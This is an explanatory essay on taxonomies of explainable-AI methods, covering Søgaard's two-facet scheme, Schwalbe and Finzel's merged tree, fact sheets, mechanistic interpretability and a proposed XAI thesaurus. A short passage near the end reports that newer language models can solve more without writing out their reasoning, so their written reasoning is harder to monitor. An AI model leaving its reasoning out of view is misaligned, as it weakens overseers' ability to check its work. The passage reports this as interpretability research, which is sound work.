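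Søgaard's second reason is better. He argues that the boundary between intrinsic and post-hoc is a continuum, because researchers can train a model and its explanation together to varying degrees. For example, a *probing classifier* is a small model that predicts some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's internal activations. Researchers normally train the probe after the network is finished, which makes it post-hoc. It is less clear how to classify a probe that they train alongside the network during the last pass through the training data.

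He gives TracIn as a real example. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines the influence of a training example on a prediction as the total reduction in the prediction's error over all the training steps that used the example. Measuring this directly requires knowing during training which prediction is to be explained. The practical version works after training, using copies of the model that developers routinely save during training. The same idea can therefore be applied during training or after it.

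The best reply is to distinguish intrinsic from post-hoc methods by whether they change the model instead. A probe is intrinsic if training it alters the network's own weights, and post-hoc if it only reads the activations, no matter when it is trained. Under this rule, both versions of TracIn are post-hoc. The rule settles the two examples, but some borderline cases remain because developers can push a network towards being understandable a little or a lot.

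Another of Søgaard's examples doesn't work. He contrasts probing classifiers with concept activation vectors, the directions that TCAV uses, and says the vectors are trained jointly with the model. But Kim and colleagues stress that users can choose their concepts after the model is trained.

Dropping the intrinsic/post-hoc distinction also has a drawback. The bank from the earlier examples may have to choose between building a model that loan officers can read and explaining the model it already has, and a taxonomy without the distinction can't represent that choice.

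### Two yes-or-no questions

Søgaard treats an explanation method as a function of a model, *w*, and a sample of inputs, *S*. He builds all methods from three types of component. Suppose the model is a neural network that predicts whether film reviews are positive.

- A *forward function* runs the network on the inputs and returns what its layers compute. It may change the inputs first, for example by deleting the word "dull" from a review.
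- A *backward function* takes the results of a forward pass and sends gradients or relevance scores back through the network.
- An *inductive function* fits a new set of parameters, *v*, by minimising some objective over the network and the sample. Training a probing classifier is one example.

His two facets follow from these components. A method is *global* if it contains at least one inductive function, and otherwise it is *local*. It is *backward* if it contains a backward function, and otherwise it is *forward*. Søgaard sorts the methods like this:

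| | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | Attention weights, attention roll-out, attention flow, time step dynamics, LIME, influence functions | Gradients, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
| **Global** | Weight pruning, correlation of representations, clustering, probing classifiers, uptraining | Gradient-based weight pruning, dynamic sparse training, binary networks, sparse coding, concept activation (TCAV) |

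Uptraining means training a simple model to imitate a network on many inputs. Pruning removes parts of a network, which leaves a simpler network and shows which parts the original needed.

A method either contains a certain component or it doesn't, so the values of each facet are mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive for any method made of these components. TCAV was neither local nor global when "global" meant "explains the whole model", but under this design it is global because it trains a classifier to find the direction for "striped".

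The drawback is that Søgaard uses "local" and "global" to describe how a method obtains an explanation, whereas they usually describe how much the explanation covers. For example, researchers use challenge datasets, which are sets of test sentences, to study a language model's general behaviour, such as whether it can handle negation. Søgaard classifies these datasets as local because the sentences don't have to be representative and researchers don't fit anything to them. Someone who wants to explain one rejected loan application therefore can't rely on the label "local" to find a suitable method.

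TCAV's other label, backward, is less certain. TCAV needs forward passes to find the direction that represents stripes and gradients to test how that direction affects the zebra score. The label in the table is correct because the method contains a backward function, but a footnote in the same paper lists concept activation among the forward methods.

The footnote may be left over from an earlier version of the scheme, in Søgaard's book *Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021). In a review of the book, *Explainable Natural Language Processing, by Anders Søgaard*, Zhang (2023) quotes a definition under which backward methods rely *solely* on quantities from backward passes. TCAV doesn't, so the book puts it in a chapter on forward methods, and it was reclassified when one word of the definition changed.

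The book also subdivides forward methods by whether they examine a network's intermediate layers, its continuous outputs or its discrete outputs. This gives eight classes, in which Zhang counts 32 kinds of method. But Chrysostomou (2022), in another review called *Explainable Natural Language Processing*, reports that the book leaves contrastive and comparative explanations outside the taxonomy. The later paper classifies contrastive methods, which explain using pairs of examples, as local.

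### Six observations about whole classes

Søgaard uses the scheme to make six general statements, which he calls observations. Some follow from his definitions, while others only describe the methods invented so far.

| Observation | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Local backward methods always produce attributions, meaning scores for input features | Experience |
| Only global methods can be unfaithful | His definition of "faithful" |
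| Global methods are at best approximately faithful, and only on data like their sample | The same definition, plus learning theory |
| Only forward methods can analyse a network layer by layer for a single input | Experience, because it relies on the claim about attributions |
| No method in one cell is equivalent to a method in another | The definitions, according to Søgaard |
| Local methods can always describe a model globally, given a representative sample | The definitions, plus the possibility of combining results |

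Søgaard is open about which of his claims are empirical. He argues that a backward pass ends with numbers for the inputs because it reverses the direction of the network's connections, but he says this isn't a formal proof. His claim about layers is easier to doubt than he suggests, because LRP calculates relevance scores for every layer on its way back to the input, and a researcher could stop halfway and examine them.

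The claim about approximate faithfulness is the most useful of the derived claims. Suppose a small decision tree imitates the film-review network. Søgaard measures the tree's unfaithfulness by ε, the expected loss when its outputs replace the network's. If the tree's output differs from the network's for 3% of film reviews, ε is 3% for reviews of that kind and unknown for restaurant reviews. "At best approximately" still allows a perfect result, since a linear model can imitate another linear model exactly.

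The claim about equivalence does not follow from the definitions, because two methods can have different components and still always give the same result. For example, a very simple model could score a review by adding up a weight for each word, with 3 for "excellent". A forward method can delete "excellent" and measure that the score drops by 3, and a backward method gets the same number from the gradient for the word's presence.

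This example only works for linear models, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists a more general one. Kernel SHAP and a direct calculation of Shapley values compute the same quantity, but Kernel SHAP fits a weighted regression, while the direct calculation only needs forward passes. Søgaard's definitions put them in different cells because only Kernel SHAP contains an inductive function. He could reply that "equivalent" means "made of the same components". The claim would then be true, but it would no longer help people find methods that give the same results, which is what he recommends it for.

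The last observation is true, since anyone who can score the words in one review can score them in a thousand and calculate an average. But the average may not mean anything. If a high age counts in favour of half the applicants at a bank and equally against the other half, the average score for age is zero, although age affected every decision.

### Is LIME local?

LIME creates a more serious problem. To explain one prediction, it looks for a simple model *g* that minimises this sum, plus a penalty if *g* is complicated:

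Σ π<sub>*x*</sub>(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

Here *f*(*z*) is the original model's output for an altered copy *z* of the input *x*, and *g*(*z*′) is the simple model's output for a simplified description of the same copy. The factor π<sub>*x*</sub>(*z*) gives more weight to copies close to *x*. LIME therefore fits new parameters by minimising an objective, which is how Søgaard defines an inductive function, and he gives linear approximation as an example. Taken literally, his definition makes LIME global, but he lists it as local.

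The best reply is the book's definition of a global method, which Zhang quotes as one whose explanations rely on a sample of *representative* inputs. LIME needs only one input and makes altered copies of it. Yatsko (2024), in a third review called *Explainable Natural Language Processing*, describes this as the difference between LIME and ordinary uptraining. The paper also says that global methods typically need representative samples, so Søgaard probably has this distinction in mind.

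It makes LIME local, but it replaces one test with another, and neither test produces all of his labels:

| Method | Fits new parameters? | Needs a representative sample? | Søgaard's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing classifier | Yes | Yes | Global |
| LIME | Yes | No | Local |
| Influence functions | Depends on the implementation | Yes, the training data | Local |
| Removing a trained network's smallest weights | No | No | Global |
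| TracIn | No | No | Global |

For pruning, Yatsko reports a third reason from the book, that it changes the model's parameters. This reason doesn't apply to TracIn, which only compares pairs of examples. In criticising Chen and colleagues, Søgaard says that methods which explain a prediction by training examples are "necessarily local", but he lists TracIn, which does this, among the global methods.

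Treating LIME as local also conflicts with Søgaard's claim that only global methods can be unfaithful. He argues that local methods don't fit anything, so they can't fit it badly. But LIME fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour near the input, and Ribeiro and colleagues describe the quantity it minimises as a measure of how *unfaithful* the simple model is. They warn that if the original model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

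### Are influence functions forward?

Influence functions answer a question about the training data: how would this prediction have changed if the model had never seen a particular example? The direct way to find out is to remove the example, train the model again and compare. Since this is far too slow to repeat for every example, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect with a formula:

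influence(*z*, *z*<sub>test</sub>) = −∇*L*(*z*<sub>test</sub>)ᵀ *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*)

*L* is the loss, a measure of the model's error. The two gradients show how the loss on the training example *z* and on the test example *z*<sub>test</sub> changes with the model's parameters. *H*, the Hessian, is a matrix of second derivatives of the loss, averaged over the training data. Its inverse accounts for how much the other training examples limit how far the parameters move.

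Søgaard lists influence functions as forward, but they should be classified as backward. They use gradients that neural networks compute through backward passes, so the method contains backward functions. The book's stricter definition also makes the method backward, because every term in the formula is a derivative.

In his defence, one could point out that the gradients are only a shortcut for estimating the difference between two forward passes, one through the original model and one through the retrained model. The estimate can be very accurate. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits and chose the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit. When they removed each image in turn and retrained the classifier, the actual changes in loss closely matched the estimates. The gradients are also taken with respect to the model's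 parameters rather than the input, unlike those in the other local backward methods.

This defence classifies a method by what it estimates rather than by what it contains. On that basis, integrated gradients might also be forward, since its scores add up to the difference between two outputs. Søgaard's definition is based on a method's components, which makes influence functions backward.

Søgaard claims that local backward methods always produce scores for input features. Influence functions score training examples instead, so they are a counterexample if they are local and backward. Søgaard avoids this counterexample only by classifying them as forward.

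He could avoid this problem by classifying them as global instead. The formula depends on the whole training set, and the book discusses influential examples in both a global and a local chapter. One of Koh and Liang's methods for handling the inverse Hessian also turns the calculation into a minimisation problem, which arguably makes it an inductive function. But then the same quantity would be global or local depending on the algorithm used to calculate it.

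This defence fails for TracIn anyway. TracIn multiplies the gradients for a training example and a test example at several points during training and adds up the results. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a positive product means that a training step on the training example also reduces the error on the test example, and the method needs no inverse Hessian. TracIn fits nothing and uses gradients, so it is local and backward by Søgaard's definitions, and it scores training examples.

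### Can a gradient be unfaithful?

Søgaard calls a method faithful if its inductive functions have zero loss. Local methods have no inductive functions, so the claim that they can't be unfaithful is true only because of this definition. It gives no information about how good gradients or LRP scores are as explanations.

Most researchers use the word differently. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. One common test is to delete the words the explanation ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes. Local methods can fail this test. For example, when "excellent" and "superb" together push a review's score to its maximum, the gradients for both words can be zero, even though deleting both might well reverse the prediction. DeepLIFT avoids this zero-gradient problem.

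Søgaard's answer is that the gradient really is zero and the method calculates it correctly. The mistake is to read "zero gradient" as "unimportant", and he acknowledges that people can misinterpret the quantities. This distinction is reasonable and helps to locate errors. If a LIME explanation is misleading, the simple model may fit badly, which a developer can measure. A misleading gradient has no fit to check, so the developer has to ask whether a gradient was the right thing to calculate.

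But people use these methods to find out what mattered to the model, and a correct number can still mislead them about that. Researchers continue to test local methods for this problem. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of models that analyse molecules, traces some failures of integrated gradients step by step. In these cases, small disturbances pass from atom to atom through the network and cause a sudden spike in the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input, which distorts the scores. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) compares explanations with the network's output and also with its internal computation on the original image.

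Søgaard's wording could also mislead people outside the field. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. In that situation, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. If an expert witness told the judge that local methods cannot be unfaithful, the statement would be correct under Søgaard's definition, but the judge would almost certainly misunderstand it.

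## A taxonomy merged from more than fifty surveys, and what it leaves out

Søgaard tried to fix XAI taxonomies by reducing them to two questions. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Gesina Schwalbe and Bettina Finzel instead merged the distinctions from other surveys into one large tree, which they call complete.

### How Schwalbe and Finzel built the tree

Schwalbe and Finzel searched Google Scholar for work from 2010 to 2021, first for XAI taxonomies and then for XAI surveys in general. For each search phrase, they read the titles of the first 300 results and the abstracts of the promising ones. They then followed the references in the papers they found. This gave them more than 70 surveys, the latest from early 2021. They describe over 50 of these in detail, chosen mostly because they are widely cited.

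A merger made sense because even the detailed surveys only partly overlap. Schwalbe and Finzel compared five of them and found that each covers some aspects the others lack.

The next step was to identify synonyms. If a method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, some authors call it "model-agnostic", others "black-box" and others "pedagogical". The merged tree has one class for all three. Other merges lose information. For example, the tree treats "faithfulness", "fidelity", "soundness" and "causality" as names for one measure, which is how accurately an explanation matches what it explains. But an explanation can match a model's outputs without identifying their cause. If all of a bank's high-earning customers live in one district and no other customers do, a rule based on district will perfectly match the outputs of a model that uses only income.

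The top level of the tree follows the order in which someone would build an explanation system:

- *Problem definition* covers the model's task, its type of data and how understandable the model already is.
- *Explanator* covers the explanation method itself: what it needs as input, what it outputs, whether users can interact with it, and mathematical constraints such as linearity.
- *Metrics* covers ways to evaluate explanations. Some need no people, some need people doing a simplified task, and some need the real application.

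To show that the tree works in practice, Schwalbe and Finzel picked more than 50 methods for variety and recency and classified them by the seven criteria they considered most significant in the literature.

### TCAV in the merged tree

TCAV, which measures how much a concept such as "striped" matters when a network recognises zebras, was one of the awkward cases for earlier taxonomies. The merged tree classifies it like this:

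| Step | Value for TCAV | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What task does the model perform? | Any | TCAV isn't tied to one type of task |
| 2. How does the model become understandable? | Post-hoc | The network is already trained |
| 3. Does the method work on any model? | No | It needs the network's internal activations and gradients |
| 4. Local or global? | Global | The result isn't about a single picture |
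| 5. What does it explain? | Inner representation | It finds a direction inside the network that stands for "striped" |
| 6. How does it present the result? | Visually | See below |
| 7. What type of result is it? | Feature importance | It scores the concept's influence |

The tree has further branches for details, such as TCAV's basic unit of information, which is a meaningful concept rather than, say, a pixel.

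Every step produces a value, so TCAV has a place in the taxonomy, but three of the values are open to dispute. At step 4, Schwalbe and Finzel define an explanation as local if it holds around one input *or a group of inputs*, and as global if it holds for all valid inputs. These definitions cover TCAV, which fell into neither category before, but its zebra score should count as local because zebra pictures are a group of inputs. The best defence of "global" is that the direction for "striped" belongs to the whole network, and only the score is about zebras.

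At step 6, TCAV's result is a fraction, which Vilone and Longo sensibly called numerical. The merged tree has no "numerical" value because it classifies presentation by the human sense involved. At step 7, the table of methods lists TCAV under feature importance, while the text also uses its concept directions as an example of prototypes. Both are reasonable, since the method produces a direction and a score, but the tree has no rule for when a method gets two values, so TCAV's place in it is ambiguous.

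### Three meanings of "complete"

Schwalbe and Finzel claim completeness for the aspects of XAI methods that matter in applications and that earlier literature had considered, as far as their search could find them. This is narrower than it may sound. A taxonomy could be complete in at least three senses:

- It is complete *for the literature* if every distinction in existing surveys has a place in it.
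- It is complete *for existing methods* if every published method has a value on each facet.
- It is complete *for possible methods* if the same would hold for any method that someone might invent.

A scheme that is complete for possible methods is also complete for existing ones, but both kinds of completeness are largely independent of completeness for the literature. A scheme that only divides methods by whether they work on any model covers every possible method but leaves out almost every distinction in the surveys. Including all of those distinctions may still leave no place for a method that the surveys missed.

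The paper's claim concerns only the first sense. Schwalbe and Finzel say their choice of example methods is far from complete. They also concede that their survey won't stay complete, and that their search terms and current fashions in AI research biased it.

Even in the first sense, the claim has a gap. Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed Samek and Müller's survey, which sorts methods mainly by functioning, and they mention differences in functioning in their own text. But their tree has no facet for functioning, unlike Speith's combined taxonomy. As a result, LRP and integrated gradients have identical entries under all seven criteria, although they work quite differently.

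The developer who chooses a method should care how it calculates its scores. Someone who knows that a method relies on plain gradients, for example, can watch for misleading zeros. Schwalbe and Finzel could reply that they promised only aspects that matter in applications, but that would justify the omission only for people such as loan officers, who don't care about the calculation.

A facet's definition also affects how well it will cover new methods. A facet with the values "yes" and "no" covers any future method, but the facet for types of result is a list: examples, counterfactuals, prototypes, feature importance, rules, projections to fewer dimensions, plots, graphs, and combinations of these. This facet is the most likely to lack a value for a new method, because it covers only the types its author thought of.

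### What 36 attributes cost

Sokol and Flach (2020) had already tried to cover the field in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, which proposes that every explanation method come with a fact sheet. The template has 36 attributes: nine functional, ten operational, eleven about usability, four about safety and two about validation.

The sheets hold information that a small taxonomy can't. For the bank's counterfactual explanations, a sheet would record whether applicants can act on the advice, since they can pay back a loan but not become younger. It would also record whether the explanations reveal the model's exact thresholds, which people could use to game or copy it, and whether anyone has tested the explanations on users. Sokol and Flach attach a sheet for LIME as an example. Later studies had found that LIME's explanations were unstable, and Sokol and Flach believe that a list like theirs could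 have helped to avoid some of these problems. This is plausible because the template includes a question about whether a method gives the same explanation for the same input, but they did not test it.

But the more attributes a scheme has, the less it groups methods together. Two yes-or-no attributes give four classes and ten give 1,024, enough for each of a thousand methods to have its own. With 36 there would be about 69 billion classes, nearly all empty. Someone could still compare two methods, or filter methods by one or two attributes, but couldn't see from the whole scheme which kinds of method exist.

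The attributes also depend on one another. A model-agnostic method, for instance, has to be post-hoc. Søgaard calls this fault redundancy. Sokol and Flach admit that some attributes look alike, and defend this partly because the sheets serve different readers. An engineer may need the technical version of a question and a user the everyday one. This is a good defence for a reference document but a weaker one for a taxonomy, where the curator has to keep all the answers consistent.

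Sokol and Flach also say that filling in a whole sheet for even one method takes a lot of time and labour, and that some questions have no single correct answer. They therefore let people complete as much as they find useful and share the work online. This makes the sheets more practical, but if the sheet for LIME covers privacy and the sheet for SHAP doesn't, readers can't use them to compare the two methods on privacy.

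Schwalbe and Finzel ran into the same limit. Their full tree has dozens of aspects, but their table of methods uses seven.

### Four newer techniques

Since early 2021, when Schwalbe and Finzel's surveys end, language models have become much more important, and so has *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to explain how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* contrasts this with input attribution, which is used to find which inputs mattered, and with behavioural evaluation, which covers only a model's outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likewise separates LIME and SHAP from mechanistic interpretability, because they describe how sensitive an output is to the inputs and not how the model computes it.

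Recent surveys classify mechanistic interpretability differently. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) divides research on explaining language models into feature attribution, the analysis of internal representations, mechanistic interpretability, and explanations in natural language. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) uses three classes, which are models that are interpretable by design, post-hoc methods, and mechanistic interpretability. The second scheme mixes criteria, as the older trees did. If "post-hoc" means explaining a model after training, most mechanistic research is post-hoc. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on language models' syntactic knowledge, examined 140 mechanistic papers and found that analysis of fully trained models clearly dominates.

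The merged tree copes with four newer techniques to different degrees:

| Technique | Closest existing values | What the tree would need |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Post-hoc, inner representation | Nothing new |
| Circuit analysis | Processing and inner representation, graph | A new facet for causal evidence |
| Activation steering | Correction by the user | A new value |
| Written reasoning | Self-explaining model, text | New values on two facets |

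A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites a layer's activations, *x*, as a sum of directions from a large learned list:

*x* ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + ... + *f<sub>k</sub>d<sub>k</sub>*

Each direction *d* is called a feature, each *f* is its strength, and the training keeps most strengths at zero. In a bank's model, one feature might be active only for applicants with unpaid debts. The merged tree already includes a similar method, ACE, which finds concepts inside an image network by clustering its activations, without a user having to name them first. The tree also has a value, "hybrid", for methods that need some of a network's intermediate results but not its full architecture. The only source of confusion is the word "feature", which means a piece of the input in "feature importance",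 so sparse autoencoders don't belong under that heading.

*Circuit analysis* is the next step. Anthropic (2025) describes first identifying features, then working out the circuits, which are the processes by which the features interact. A circuit in the bank's model might lead from "low income" and "unpaid debts" to "can't afford the repayments", and from there to a rejection. A diagram of this circuit would fit in the tree, because the tree includes a method that draws an image network's concepts and their parts as a graph.

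Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy has no category for the kind of evidence behind the diagram. A researcher might only have noticed that the features tend to be active together, or might have switched off "unpaid debts" and seen the rejection disappear. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for interpretability experiments with a library of 32 methods in eleven families, warns that a strongly active component isn't necessarily one that the behaviour depends on. *The Grammar of Transformers* has a separate facet for whether a study observes, intervenes or does both, because observation and intervention can lead to the same diagram. Schwalbe and Finzel can't record this difference under "causality", because they merged that entry with faithfulness.

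The new facet should also record *where* a researcher intervenes, because researchers using LIME intervene too, by changing the input. A method's classification can also depend on how it is used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that an ordinary probe only shows what information can be read from a network's activations, but it can become part of a mechanistic analysis if researchers use the direction it finds to change the network's behaviour. A database would need separate entries for these two uses.

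*Activation steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) tags each paper it surveys with the part of the network under study, the method for locating it and the method for steering it. Papers that only analyse or monitor a model get a dash for steering. The closest match for steering in the merged tree is the branch for interactivity, where users can correct a system. Schwalbe and Finzel define such corrections as relabelling data or constraining how the model learns. Steering leaves the training data and the weights unchanged, so it fits neither category and the branch needs another value.

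Steering can test an explanation of a model. If adding the supposed direction for "unpaid debts" doesn't make rejections more likely, the direction probably doesn't represent what the researcher thought. In this role, steering is an intervention and belongs under the new causal facet. It falls outside the taxonomy's domain when a company only wants a more polite chatbot, because it then controls the model without explaining it.

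The last technique is the simplest to use. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read this text as an explanation. The merged tree has a class for self-explaining models, which includes a driving system that describes its steering decisions in words. However, its list of result types has no entry for a chain of reasoning steps. Schwalbe and Finzel put the driving system under rules and feature importance, but such a chain need not be either.

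The class of self-explaining models should also have two values, one for when a model uses its written reasoning to reach the answer and one for when it writes a justification afterwards. Deleting the text can change the answer only in the first case.

The tree doesn't need another facet for whether the text is honest, because faithfulness is already among its metrics. But honesty needs checking more than before, because a model that can work out more of a problem without writing it down can leave more of its reasoning out of the text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

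### Neurons or learned features

Within "inner representation", Schwalbe and Finzel distinguish methods that explain single units, such as neurons, from those that explain vectors (directions across many neurons) or whole layers. In late 2026, researchers were arguing about whether units, vectors or layers are the right thing to study in language models.

Individual neurons are hard to study because many of them are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network that runs out of neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them, and sparse autoencoders are meant to do this.

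In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the famous neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on the chosen thresholds, such as how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

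Other groups have also found that neurons are more useful than people thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron adds the name "John" both when the text calls for the author of the fourth Gospel and when it calls for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. This neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it has a single effect on the output. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

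The dispute continues. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Potts commented before Goodfire published its technical evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). In one of the paper's tests, keeping only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the parts of a model that were in use raised the model's loss by just 2.9%.

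inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of test on 23 open models, with the same limit on the loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token (a word or part of a word) falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models get larger. But the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, someone trying to follow a large model's computation would have far more of them to read. The evidence that single neurons are readable is now fairly strong, but it doesn't follow that whole models are.

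A taxonomy doesn't have to settle this, since the merged tree includes both "units" and "vectors", but the two categories aren't mutually exclusive. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, whenever a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the running total that the model's layers pass along. A neuron is therefore a unit with its own vector. Shone and Dunlap found that steering with these vectors worked about as well as steering with vectors from trained methods.

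Classifying methods by where their directions come from would be clearer. The source can be the network's own neurons, examples that a user supplies (as in TCAV), or a second trained model such as a sparse autoencoder. Developers could also see how much work to expect, because the neurons already exist, while the other two sources need labelled examples or extra training.

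## A shared vocabulary for explainability: what a thesaurus can fix

Some disagreements between XAI taxonomies are only about words, such as whether to say "feature relevance" or "feature importance". The problem gets worse outside computer science, because lawyers and sociologists often use words like "transparent" to mean something else. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz et al., 2022) tries to define terms that all of these groups could share.

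### Eighteen experts and nine words

The project began with a public online round table in April 2021, to which the organisers invited 18 experts covering eight fields: law, ethics, cognitive psychology, machine learning, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit symbols and rules), sociology, labour rights and healthcare. The organisers chose the experts based on their publications, interest and availability. For each field, they included at least one expert from outside AI4Media, the EU-funded project that endorsed the event.

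Graziani and colleagues then compared the definitions in 16 machine learning papers, traced the etymology of nine words and recorded how each field understands them. They don't report a vote or any other measure of agreement among the experts, so their definitions are best read as proposals.

In the papers that Graziani and colleagues reviewed, six researchers or groups treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, and eight distinguish them. The review cites Lipton's essay on interpretability as an example of both uses, which shows how hard it is to tell which one a writer intends.

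### Interpretable, explainable and transparent

Graziani and colleagues propose these general meanings:

- An AI system is *interpretable* if someone can translate its working principles and outcomes into language that people understand, without affecting the system's validity.
- *Explainable* AI is the branch of research that generates explanations for complex AI systems, for example by showing which features or concepts a system used.
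- A system is *transparent* if people know the role of its internal parts and its overall behaviour, and can simulate it.

The first definition comes from mathematical logic, where interpreting a theory means translating it into another theory so that every theorem still holds. Taken literally, this would rule out LIME, whose weighted sum only approximates the original model. Graziani and colleagues therefore also allow approximations that preserve validity as much as possible. This is sensible, but they don't limit how rough the approximation can be, so it is unclear which approximations qualify.

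The proposal separates "interpretable" from "explainable". A system can be interpretable because it is simple, because it produces its own explanations, or because someone explains it with a post-hoc method. Graziani and colleagues use "explainable AI" only for the post-hoc methods, so they would call a small decision tree interpretable but not explainable AI, although many other authors would count it as both. In their diagram of how other fields use the two words, however, they treat them as synonyms, because most of the social sciences do.

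"Transparent" is the hardest of the three. In EU law, it means roughly that people receive meaningful information about the logic behind a system. Graziani and colleagues use a car to show how engineers and legislators understand the word differently. An engineer thinks of the pistons and how they drive the engine, while a legislator thinks of whether the driver knows how to start, stop and steer.

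Suppose a bank's lawyer asks whether its lending model is transparent. The developer says no, because the model is a large neural network that nobody can simulate. But the bank might tell every rejected applicant which facts affected the decision and what income would have been enough, which is closer to what the lawyer wanted to know. Conversely, a decision tree that the developer can follow step by step isn't transparent in the legal sense if applicants never receive an explanation they can understand.

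The two senses overlap. Graziani and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Bibal and colleagues, who distinguish four levels of explanation that the law may require for private decisions. The lowest is a list of the main features behind a decision, which LIME could supply if its approximation is good. The highest is an understandable representation of the whole model, which is close to what engineers mean by transparency.

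Graziani and colleagues record this disagreement, but a glossary can't settle it. EU documents weren't consistent with each other. An expert group's ethics guidelines had treated explainability and traceability as parts of transparency, but a draft of the AI Act, which has since become law, used "transparency" without referring to either. Graziani and colleagues suggest that legislators could amend the text, and that otherwise the EU's Court of Justice would have to interpret it.

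The paper that provides the glossary also uses terms inconsistently. It defines local interpretability in one place as explaining the outcome for a single input, and in another as explaining one prediction *or a group of predictions*. It cites SHAP as an example of a local method in one table and of a global family in another. It recommends local techniques for achieving interpretability, but its table of techniques lists no local family as providing it.

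### A thesaurus of ten terms

Much of the paper by Graziani and colleagues is a glossary, with a general definition for most terms and extra definitions for particular fields. A thesaurus would add links between the terms. CLARIN, a European research infrastructure for language data, quotes the American standard for such vocabularies, which lists three main methods of control: defining the scope of each term, linking synonyms and near-synonyms, and distinguishing homographs (words with the same spelling but different meanings).

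There doesn't seem to be a published thesaurus of XAI methods, though one may exist. The following fragment is an illustration made for this text, based on labels from published taxonomies.

| Preferred term | Synonyms | Scope note |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate models | Explanation by simplification | Simpler models that imitate another model. Not for changes to the original model |
| Local surrogates | – | Surrogates that imitate a model around one input |
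| Global surrogates | – | Surrogates that imitate a model on all its inputs |
| Local explanations | Instance-based explanations | Explanations of a single output |
| Example-based explanations | Case-based explanations | Explanations that present particular inputs |
| Counterfactual explanations | – | Changes to the input that would alter the output |
| Feature importance | Feature relevance, feature attribution | Scores for input features, for one output or the whole model. Not for scores of concepts |
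| Heatmaps | Saliency maps | Pictures that highlight the pixels that mattered |
| Transparency (mechanism) | – | How well people know a model's parts and can simulate it |
| Transparency (information) | – | How much meaningful information people receive about a system's logic |

The links between the terms are:

| Term | Broader | Narrower | Related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate models | – | Local surrogates, global surrogates | – |
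| Local surrogates | Surrogate models, local explanations | – | Feature importance |
| Global surrogates | Surrogate models | – | – |
| Local explanations | – | Local surrogates, counterfactual explanations | – |
| Example-based explanations | – | Counterfactual explanations | – |
| Counterfactual explanations | Local explanations, example-based explanations | – | – |
| Feature importance | – | – | Local surrogates, heatmaps |
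| Heatmaps | – | – | Feature importance |
| Transparency (mechanism) | – | – | Transparency (information) |
| Transparency (information) | – | – | Transparency (mechanism) |

Messori (2024) explains in *The CLARIN Thesaurus* that when several terms name the same concept, terminologists choose between them based on how specialists use them. Clarity is another reasonable criterion, and "surrogate models" is clearer than "explanation by simplification", which is easy to misread.

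In SKOS, the entries for "feature importance" and "local surrogates" look like this:

```
ex:featureImportance rdf:type skos:Concept;
  skos:prefLabel "feature importance"@en;
  skos:altLabel "feature relevance"@en;
  skos:altLabel "feature attribution"@en;
  skos:scopeNote "Scores for input features, for one
    output or the whole model. Not for scores of
    concepts."@en;
  skos:related ex:localSurrogates;
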